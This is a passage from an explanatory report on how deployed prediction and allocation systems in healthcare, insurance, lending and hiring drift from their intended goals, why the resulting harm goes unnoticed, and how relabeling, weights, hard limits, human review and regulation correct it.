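### Reports that leave out the harm

Operators usually report on the target the system optimises, and even when they report on the right outcome, a good average can hide harm to a small group. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) used records of 78,475 visits to an American hospital to simulate an emergency department adding laboratory results to a model that predicts which patients will need a hospital bed. Some patients had no laboratory results three hours after arrival, when the model made its predictions.

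The researchers compared this update with a model retrained on the old kinds of data. Each model flagged the riskiest 20% of patients. The update caught more of the patients who later needed a bed, so a hospital would have reported an improvement. But it caught only 4.2% of those without laboratory results, compared with 18.8% for the retrained model. At a second hospital the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%. Sicker patients were more likely to have had tests, and patients with results made up most of those flagged. The simulation used past records, so it did not affect anyone's care.

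Insurers' published figures are also averages. US rules now make many insurers publish their denial rates, but only for all medical services combined. KFF has shown that Medicare Advantage insurers deny post-acute care much more often than care in general, which a combined rate conceals. Insurers can also leave out the number of cases, so one that reports approving 0% of appeals may have rejected them all or received none, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

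### People who leave no record

*Hidden Tails* (2026) uses data from LendingClub, an American online lender. In 2012 LendingClub issued 53,367 of the loans in the dataset, of which 8,644 defaulted, and rejected 337,277 applications. Nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid, so if LendingClub had approved everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2% to 89%. The true figure is unlikely to be near either end, but the lender cannot work it out from its own records.

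Denials of medical care also often go unchallenged. Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, and patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). About 3.6 million denials were therefore never appealed. These figures cover all reviews, with or without AI.

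Asking for feedback may not do much to reveal the divergence. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) reports that only 1.6% of users rated the answers of one language-model system for hospital staff. Those users were clinicians, and patients could not rate the answers.

### Harm that looks like bad luck

Suppose lenders refuse 20% of reliable borrowers in general, but 30% of those in one group. Of every 30 reliable borrowers refused in that group, 10 would have got a loan under the general rate, but none of the 30 can tell whether they are among the 10. About 300 reliable borrowers from each group, most of whom have never met, would have to pool their results to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference statistically.

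They would also need to know that an algorithm was involved. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than a quarter of health insurers tell doctors and hospitals about their own use of AI, and that only half have a process for deciding when to tell patients.

### Trade secrets and rewards

A hospital that buys a model often has to rely on the vendor's account of how well it works. Independent tests of Epic's first sepsis model gave AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models, including those for deterioration, readmission, end-of-life care and missed appointments, generally performed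 worse in outside tests than in the company's own. A hospital can test a model on its own patients without seeing the code, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without doing so.

Some operators have too many systems to check. Mello and colleagues cite a large insurer with 1,000 AI tools and think meaningful oversight is unrealistic at that scale.

Managers also have a reason not to look for the divergence. KFF Health News reports that executives at nearly every major American health insurer told Wall Street analysts that using AI in coverage decisions would save money. Those savings could come harmlessly from faster approvals, but any that come from wrongful denials also appear in the accounts as a success, and a manager who investigates risks making the results look worse.

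### A loop that hides itself

Retraining can turn a small gap in the records into a larger one. In an invented example, an insurer has 10,000 nurse appointments a year and at first divides them equally between two groups of the same size and level of illness, one in town and one in the countryside. Town members keep every appointment, but country members miss one in ten because the bus does not come. The insurer records only completed visits. Each year it retrains a model on those records and divides the next year's appointments in proportion to the predicted visits.

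If $s_n$ is the country members' share of appointments in year $n$, then

$$s_{n+1} = \frac{0.9\,s_n}{0.9\,s_n + (1-s_n)}.$$

| Year | Country appointments | Country visits recorded | Town appointments and visits | Country share predicted for next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 5,000 | 47.4% |
| 2 | 4,737 | 4,263 | 5,263 | 44.8% |
| 3 | 4,475 | 4,028 | 5,525 | 42.2% |
| 4 | 4,216 | 3,795 | 5,784 | 39.6% |

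By year 4, country members complete 16% fewer visits than in year 1, although they are just as ill and the bus is no less reliable. An accuracy report would make things worse. In year 2 the model predicts that country members will make 47.4% of the visits, but they make 44.8%, so the model appears to overestimate their need and the insurer lowers its estimate.

The loop would be much weaker if the records included care that did not depend on the insurer's appointments. If each group also made 5,000 recorded visits a year to other clinics, the country share would settle at about 47.5%.

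*Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (2026) describes the cost-based hospital score as a feedback loop, in which low past spending leads to a low score and then to less care. Obermeyer and colleagues documented the low scores but did not follow the model through repeated retraining, so their study doesn't show that the gap grew.

In health insurance, Mello's Stanford team warns about tools that predict whether an appeal will succeed. If an insurer has usually rejected appeals for a treatment, the tool will predict failure. Doctors may then stop appealing, which gives the insurer an incentive to keep denying the treatment. But AI has not been shown to increase wrongful denials, and the team says no study has compared reviews with and without it, according to Becker's *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers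 say*.

Feedback loops in lending can come from approving too many people as well as too few. In the lending model in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), a borrower's credit score rises after repayment, falls after default and stays the same after a rejection. If repayment adds 10 points and default removes 75, refusing everyone in a group freezes their scores, but lending to people with a default risk above about 12% lowers their scores on average. *FairSense* (2025) describes how a lender that approves two groups at equal rates at first can become unfair later, as one group's scores fall. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates a lender that sees repayment only on approved loans. Some settings led the lender to approve too many people and widened the gap between groups. These results show that such loops are possible, but not how common they are among real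 lenders.

Successful systems can also corrupt their own data. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* explains that a correct warning can look like a false alarm if doctors act on it and prevent the predicted outcome. Retraining on such data may lead the model to disregard useful signs, according to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* reports that the developers of Scotland's score for predicting emergency admissions faced this problem when they built its fourth version, because family doctors could already see and act on scores from the third.

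A model can also look accurate because it causes harm, which is harder to notice. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will probably die, so doctors withhold a treatment that would have saved 40 of them. Only 10 survive, and the model looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* works out when this can happen, and finds that if a model gets worse at ranking patients by risk, that may be a sign that it is helping them.

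### When many operators share a model

A borrower wrongly refused by one lender can try another, but this helps less if both lenders use the same model. Suppose five lenders each refuse 20% of reliable borrowers. Of every 10,000 reliable borrowers, all five would refuse about 3 if their mistakes were independent, and 2,000 if they shared a model and a cut-off. Real lenders fall in between, because even different models often use the same credit files.

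The most direct measurements come from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position recommended or rejected them based on how they played. An applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, so different employers often judged the same results. Some employers also used exactly the same model.

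Of the people who applied for four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. Of those who applied for ten, they rejected 4% from all ten. If each decision were independent and had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, these figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues also found many more repeated rejections than chance would produce when they used the actual rate for each position.

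This does not prove that the rejections were mistakes. Someone unsuited to ten jobs would probably also be rejected by ten separate human reviewers. The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment with fictitious applications to large American companies, where repeated rejections were about as common as chance would predict. But that experiment's designers had made the applications equally appealing, which removed one reason for employers to agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree too often depends on the baseline used for comparison.

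A simulation better indicates whether the rejected applicants were simply unsuitable. The vendor ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. To cut their chance of being rejected everywhere to 0.1%, applicants would have needed to apply for about 25 positions similar to those they had chosen, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

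The vendor's overall figures also hid differences between jobs. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above American regulators' warning level of 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues tested positions separately, 10.6% had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants.

Shared models may matter less where the number of places is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without one however the employers choose. They add that a shared algorithm could make discrimination easier to find, but accept that sharing excludes more people if every employer hires anyone above a fixed score. Loans and insured treatment are closer to the fixed-score case, because a bank or an insurer can approve one more person without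 refusing another. Donated livers are closer to the case where the number of jobs is fixed.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that, with a fixed number of places to fill, employers who share an algorithm can make worse decisions overall than if each used its own method. This can happen even when the shared algorithm is more accurate, because the employers lose the benefit of independent judgements.

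Human judgement isn't always independent either. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that commercial AI systems tended to fail on the same cases, but when it compared models with dermatologists on skin disease, the dermatologists' results were even more uniform. Using different models can help less than expected. In a simulated job market, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more applicants got no interviews when employers used models from the same company than when employers picked models at random. The difference was small compared with the effect of everyone using the same model.

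### How long discovery took

The table gives the main cases. For some of them, there may have been earlier complaints.

| Case | Start of use | Public evidence by | Who found it | People exposed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based hospital score | Unknown, but by 2015 | 2019 | University researchers | About 200 million a year for scores of this kind | Vendor worked on a new label; effect on patients unknown |
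| UK liver score | March 2018 | 2023 | Unknown; a 2024 study added evidence | 781 on the list in March 2025; total unknown | Formal review; redesign pending |
| Epic sepsis model | 2018 | 2021 | University researchers | Unknown; hundreds of hospitals | New version in 2022 |
| nH Predict (alleged) | Unknown | 2023 | Patients' families | Unknown | Lawsuits continue |
| Pittsburgh signals | 2012 | 2018 | Pedestrians and cyclists | Unknown | City adjusted the signals |
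| Waymo and school buses | August 2025 software release | October 2025 | Media and schools | Unknown | Recall; more violations in 2026 |
| Earnest loans (alleged) | Unknown, but before September 2017 | 2025 | Massachusetts attorney general | Unknown | \$2.5 million settlement |
| Credit limit increases | Unknown, but by 2014 | 2025 | Economists with Federal Reserve data | Unknown; about 12% of cards a year get an increase | Unknown |
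| Meituan and Ele.me | Limits fell from 2017 | 2020 | *Renwu* magazine | Unknown | Government told platforms to relax limits |
| Amazon's pace | Unknown | 2022 | Amazon's own team in 2020; later state inspectors | About 423,000 in Amazon's study | Judge dismissed citations; dispute continues |
| Foodinho's rider score | Unknown | 2021 | Data protection authority | About 19,000 | Two fines |

The Waymo fault became public within two months, because the cars passed school buses in full view and many of the buses had cameras. The problems with the sepsis score took about three years to become public, and those with the liver score took about five. In both cases, researchers had to compare the system's output with patients' records. In six of the 11 cases, the delay cannot be calculated because nobody outside the operator seems to know when the system came into use.

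### What late discovery costs

Some harm is permanent. Once a surgeon transplants a liver into one patient, it cannot go to another. In one year, 69 people in the UK died waiting for a liver, according to agediscrimination.info. That figure covers everyone on the list and doesn't show how many would have lived under a different score. Younger patients were already waiting longer than older ones before the score existed, so the algorithm cannot explain the whole age gap.

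Delay also damages the records needed to correct a system. At LendingClub, 86% of the 2012 applications in the dataset have no repayment outcome, and no later audit can recover one. Unplanned changes also make records harder to compare. NHS Blood and Transplant reports that in September 2019 an "unexpected and untested change" altered how many patients the UK liver scheme listed as candidates for particular livers. Anyone comparing results before and after that date has to allow for it.

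Foodinho shows the financial cost of delay most clearly. Italy's data protection authority fined it €2.6 million in 2021 and another €5 million in 2024, partly because riders still had no proper way to challenge automated decisions. Earnest settled for \$2.5 million almost eight years after it stopped using the disputed college default rate for refinancing. These sums do not measure the harm, and some of the largest claims, such as those against UnitedHealth, are still undecided.

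Loss of trust is the hardest harm to measure. About two-thirds of people on Medicare told KFF that insurers' delays and denials were a major problem. That figure covers all reviews, so it does not measure how much trust insurers lost because of an algorithm, or because a problem took years to become public.

### Are the known cases typical?

The known cases don't show how common divergence is, because they came to light only where someone had data, a camera or a lawyer. Nobody knows what share of serious cases outsiders discover. If it is half, the 11 known cases imply 22 in total, and if it is 1%, they imply 1,100. The known cases also probably involve larger operators and more visible harm than the rest.

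But the objection does not weaken the evidence that ordinary checks can miss serious harm, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a model can predict costs accurately and still fail to identify sick patients.

Studies that cover a whole set of systems avoid part of the problem, because they also count the systems that show no sign of harm. Bommasani and colleagues had enough data to test 772 of the vendor's positions for differences affecting Black applicants. About 82 crossed the regulators' warning level, so roughly nine in ten did not. But the data came from one vendor, which agreed to share it and says it tries to remove bias from its models, so other vendors may do better or worse.

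A random sample would give a better estimate. If regulators sampled 50 deployed systems, audited each one against an independent outcome and found that ten had the wrong target, they could estimate the rate at 20%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

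## What corrects the divergence, and how well do corrections hold?

An operator that finds its system optimising for the wrong thing can change what the system predicts, how it scores options or what it is allowed to do. The operator can also ask the people affected what they want, give a person the final decision, or stop using the system. Lawmakers can require any of these. Most of the evidence on how well these corrections work comes from past records and simulations, not from following people after a correction.

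### Changing the label

If a prediction model has the wrong target, its developers can retrain it on a label closer to the goal. The best evidence that this works is the hospital experiment in which researchers changed only the label and nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group ranked highest for extra care. The hospital already had the chronic illness records needed for the new label, so the change took little extra work.

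A new label is still a proxy, and it can miss some of the same people. The updated sepsis model learns from a clinical definition that counts only patients whose infection the staff suspected. Some labels don't exist, such as repayment by people who never got a loan. A better label doesn't remove a conflict of interest either, since an insurer could predict each patient's needs perfectly and still stop paying before those needs end.

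### Adding a weight

A scheduler or learning controller scores its options with a formula, so its developers can add a term for a harm the formula omits and give it a weight. In the Manchester simulation, a heavier weight on pedestrian delay cut the average wait from 14 minutes to 26 seconds. Someone still has to find the right weight, and the Sim2Signal methods for estimating it could not make the training simulator calculate harms it had left out.

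Developers of prediction models use weights to tell a model that some mistakes are worse than others. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they multiply the penalty on pneumonia cases by 99 during training. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, compared this common practice with ordinary training followed by an adjustment. If the ordinary model gives a probability $q$ of pneumonia, the adjusted prediction is

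$$p = \frac{99q}{99q + (1-q)}.$$

The adjusted prediction passes 50% when $q$ passes 1%, so a doctor who acts on it will treat even fairly unlikely cases as pneumonia. The table gives averages over five training runs on chest X-rays. The loss for both methods uses the 99-to-1 weights, which reflect the user's own values, and lower is better.

| Condition with the extra weight | Loss, weights in training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Gain in value of final decisions from adjusting afterwards |
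|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 5.8% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 2.3% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.0% |
| Infiltration (cloudy areas in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.0% |

Training with the user's values gave worse predictions by those values in all four cases, although it made no difference to the final decisions in two of them. Autor and colleagues explain this by separating how a model learns the likelihood of each condition during training from how it chooses a prediction based on what it has learned. The weights produce the right choice but reduce the reward for learning. With a weight of 99, a 30% chance of pneumonia becomes a prediction of 97.7% and a 60% chance becomes 99.3%. These predictions are so close that the model gains little by learning to tell such patients apart.

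A doctor would treat both patients as having pneumonia, so distinguishing between them doesn't affect their treatment. It probably still helps because the X-ray features that separate them are also useful for patients near 1%, where the decision changes. The experiments compared training methods and did not isolate this mechanism, so the explanation is less certain than the result.

The result may not apply everywhere. Autor and colleagues tested image classifiers on X-rays and two sets of everyday photographs, mostly with the same extreme weight. Their theory does not cover systems that act repeatedly, such as traffic controllers, or data that change after deployment. They note that weighted training might do better where cases are very easy to tell apart. Ignoring the costs was worse than either method. Adjusting predictions afterwards helps only if the model predicts the right thing, because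 it cannot turn a forecast of medical costs into a diagnosis.

### Setting a hard limit

When an operator protects something by adding a weighted penalty to the system's objective, the system will still harm it whenever the gain from doing so exceeds the penalty. A hard limit instead excludes some options, however much the system would gain from them.

Suppose a delivery company's scheduler can give each driver a break of 0 to 45 minutes. A minute of work is worth \$0.40 to the company in most weeks and \$0.60 before Christmas. The company could add a weight of \$0.50 for each minute of break, or require a break of at least 30 minutes.

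| Value of a working minute | No protection | Weight of \$0.50 | Limit of 30 minutes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$0.40 | 0 minutes | 45 minutes | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
| \$0.60 | 0 minutes | 0 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

With only the weight, the scheduler gives drivers a full 45-minute break in ordinary weeks but none in the weeks when they are most tired. The break drops straight from 45 minutes to zero because the formula values every minute of break equally. If the first few minutes counted for more, the break would shrink gradually. With only the limit, drivers always get the minimum break but never more. With both, they get the full break in ordinary weeks and the minimum when they are most tired.

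Sydney's lower limit on signal cycles reportedly shortened pedestrian waits, so a hard limit can work on real streets. But a scheduler that cannot shorten the break can still cut the time it allows for each delivery. The software also has to enforce the limit, and Amazon says technical problems prevented this in its trial of forced breaks. A limit can also be too rigid, as with the car stuck behind a broken-down lorry. If two limits conflict, someone has to decide in advance which one takes priority.

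### Asking people what they value

The developer or operator usually chooses the numbers for weights and limits. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, tried to get them from a wider group. The United States is reviewing how it allocates donor hearts. For lungs, officials have already asked the public to compare patient attributes, such as blood type and distance from the donor. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that asking about attributes confuses means with ends. They asked people what the whole system should achieve, and had an algorithm work out which patient should get each heart.

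Each question showed two possible sets of results for the country. In one example, option B would add 0.7 life-years per donor heart and raise one-year survival on the waiting list by 13.8 percentage points. But it would lower the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities by 5.5 points. Participants could choose A or B, or say it was too close to call.

The method assumes that each person values a set of results by a weighted sum of six objectives. If $x_k$ is the result on objective $k$, scaled so that higher is better, and $w_k$ is its weight, then preferring A to B means that

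$$\sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k\left(x_k^A - x_k^B\right) > 0.$$

Each answer rules out the weights that would have favoured the other option. The algorithm picks questions that cut through the middle of the remaining possibilities. If 30 questions do not narrow the possibilities enough, it switches to a slower method with a mathematical guarantee of accuracy. Participants needed about 40 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74.

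The researchers then asked each person ten more randomly chosen questions. The estimated weights predicted 76% of the answers, or 80% excluding questions that people had said were too close to call. Language models that also read participants' written reasons did no better.

To turn the average weights into a policy, the team used records from January to March 2019 to calculate the best allocations in hindsight. They then trained a neural network to imitate those choices without hindsight. When a heart becomes available, the policy adds a learned correction to each patient's predicted gain in life-years, to account for the other five objectives. The table shows how this policy performed in a simulation of April to December 2019. The "life-years only" policy gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain.

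| Objective | Average weight | Current rules | Life-years only | New policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival among patients without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
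| Transplant rate, patients who are biologically hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Overall score | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |

The new policy reached 95% of the best possible score, compared with 66% for the current rules. These percentages depend on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary. A better measure is how much of the gap between the current rules and perfect foresight each policy closes. The new policy closes 84% of it, and the life-years policy, which doesn't use the survey, closes 77%. Using the survey mostly raises the transplant rate for disadvantaged and hard-to-match patients.

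About nine-tenths of the new policy's improvement over the current rules comes from life-years, and that gain is probably overestimated. The survival models that guide the policy also estimate how long each patient would have lived, so their errors inflate the estimated gain, which is another case of regressional Goodhart.

The values may not be representative either. Only 26 people from academic communities finished the survey, 14 of them with doctorates, and another 22 quit after an average of about eight questions. Zilberstein and colleagues do not report how many were patients or transplant doctors. Participants also disagreed considerably about how much life-years and survival on the waiting list should count, and averaging their weights does not resolve this.

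No hospital has used the policy. A simulation of past records cannot show how transplant centres would respond to it, for example by changing which treatments they give or which patients they list. Several of the same researchers argue in another 2026 paper that allocation policies should account for incentives to make such changes.

### Language models as judges of who gets a kidney

Asking a language model would be quicker than asking people, but the answers can differ. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 the same choices between two patients that earlier researchers had given people. The models usually agreed with the majority when one patient was better placed in every respect, but differed when they had to weigh one consideration against another. Most people gave more weight to a patient's youth than to light drinking,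 while many of the models did the opposite. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of health or drinking. People generally favoured the patient with more dependants, whereas one Claude model favoured the one with fewer.

The models also gave much more uniform answers than people did. In one set of 14 choices, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models' answers. When flipping a coin was an option, people chose it regularly and the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option, for instance as a request for more information, made little difference for most models.

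Patients may reasonably want a system to treat identical cases identically, so uniformity isn't always a fault. The danger is that a doctor who sees one confident answer won't know that people disagree about the case.

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. After training, the best model predicted further decisions by the same people with 77% accuracy, up from 58%, but a simple decision tree did about as well. The trained models began flipping coins, but over 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. The scenarios left out most of the medical facts, and newer models may behave differently.

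### Requiring human review

Many operators say that a person makes the final decision. Suppose a system is wrong in a share $e$ of cases. Reviewers correct a share $c$ of its mistakes but also overturn a share $d$ of its correct recommendations. The error rate after review is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)d.$$

If the system is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers correct 30% of its mistakes but overturn 5% of its correct recommendations, the error rate rises from 10% to 11.5%. Reviewers have a harder time improving on a system as it becomes more accurate.

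In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for the least experienced and 46% for the most experienced. By the formula above, review by the most experienced group would be more accurate than accepting every suggestion only if the system was wrong in more than about 28% of cases.

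Explaining the system's reasoning may not help much. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, also in 2023, gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly on their own. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and images showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used did not significantly reduce the drop.

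Making people decide for themselves before they see an AI's advice looks more promising. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people on a nutrition task, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs like this reduced reliance on wrong advice. Participants liked these designs least, and most had no professional stake in the answer, so it isn't clear how well they would work in a busy hospital.

Reviewers also need time and permission to disagree. An operator can test whether they have both by inserting cases where the recommendation is known to be wrong and counting how many they catch. But even attentive reviewers see only the cases the system sends them. A nurse who checks the patients on a call list will not see a sick person whom the system left off it.

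### What the law requires

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties for uses it classes as high-risk. These include credit scoring, employment screening and critical infrastructure, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Suppliers must manage risks, check their data for bias and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act also mentions feedback loops and the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. The credit category leaves out fraud detection, so these duties may not help customers whose accounts are wrongly frozen.

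The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert*. As of December 2026, a European bank therefore does not yet have to meet these duties for its credit model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This makes audits easier, because auditors need such data to compare groups.

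The EU's Platform Work Directive addresses delivery riders' problems more directly. It requires a person to decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account, and lets workers ask for an explanation and a review of important automated decisions. It also bars platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country misses that deadline, riders generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

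Several US states limit the use of AI in decisions about medical coverage. Maryland and Nebraska prohibit insurers from denying, delaying or changing care solely because of an algorithm's output, according to Mondaq (2026). Arizona requires medical directors to use independent judgement and requires clinical staff to review each denial individually. Older laws in California and Illinois call for individual assessments by clinicians. In March 2026, Indiana passed a bill that bars insurers from automatically reducing the level at which they pay a claim unless a person has reviewed the medical record.

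A doctor can technically satisfy a ban on decisions based "solely" on AI by signing a batch of denials without reading them. Arizona's wording is stricter, but to enforce it, regulators would need records of how long reviewers spent and how often they disagreed with the software. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage coverage decisions or to employers that fund their own health plans. Requiring a clinician to review denials does not change who profits from them. Medicare's WISeR pilot has such a requirement, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation alleges that participating companies can keep up to 20% of the savings from denied care.

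Federal protection in credit has weakened. Under *disparate-impact* liability, a lender can break the law with a neutral-looking rule that harms a protected group more than others, even if nobody intended it. This doctrine can reach problems like label choice bias and the college default rate in the Earnest case. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then issued a final rule, effective from 21 July 2026, amending its disparate-impact regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026)). According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the CFPB asserts in the rule that the Act does not cover disparate impact at all, and a lawsuit in Washington, D.C., seeks to overturn the rule.

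Lenders still have reasons to test for such effects. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) notes that disparate-impact liability remains under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists Massachusetts, which brought the Earnest case, among the states that keep strict rules. A borrower's protection from a badly chosen target now depends more on the type of loan and the state.

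### Leaving the decision to people

Removing the software works best when one feature causes the harm. Tesla ended its cars' rolling stops by disabling the feature that produced them. But removing software doesn't change the operator's aims and incentives. UnitedHealthcare says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for nursing facility reviews, yet its refusal rate for nursing facilities was about the same before and after the date it gives for the change.

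The people who take over from an AI system may also do worse, as the allegations about Earnest's underwriters suggest. The case against automating is strongest where mistakes are irreversible and nobody records the outcome that would reveal them. Even then, the lack of records is a reason to start keeping them, because human decisions made without AI would be just as hard to check.

### Why a correction needs its own test

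An operator that judges a correction by its own records can repeat the original mistake. If the insurer trained its model to predict recorded diagnoses instead of costs, its records would show more sick people on the call list even if the model still missed members who never see a doctor. To catch this, the insurer has to test a random sample of members before and after the change.

A before-and-after comparison can still mislead, because other things change at the same time. Waymo's school bus fix is hard to judge partly because its cars were driving many more miles by the following spring. To separate the new label's effect from other changes, the insurer could introduce it in half its regions, chosen by lottery, and have nurses measure how many members in each half have uncontrolled diabetes.

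| Regions | Before | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New label | 20% | 14% | −6 points |
| Old label | 20% | 17% | −3 points |

The new label accounts for 3 points, not 6. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, the nurses would have to test about 5,000 members in each half at each date. The lottery matters because a manager would naturally start with the worst regions, some of which would have improved anyway after an unlucky year.

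The test also has to run long enough. Riders, doctors and borrowers may take months to learn what a new target rewards, so an early success can fade. A correction's drawbacks can fade too. In Amazon's trial of job rotation, the initial slowdown had disappeared by the end, so a manager who stopped early would have rejected rotation as too slow.
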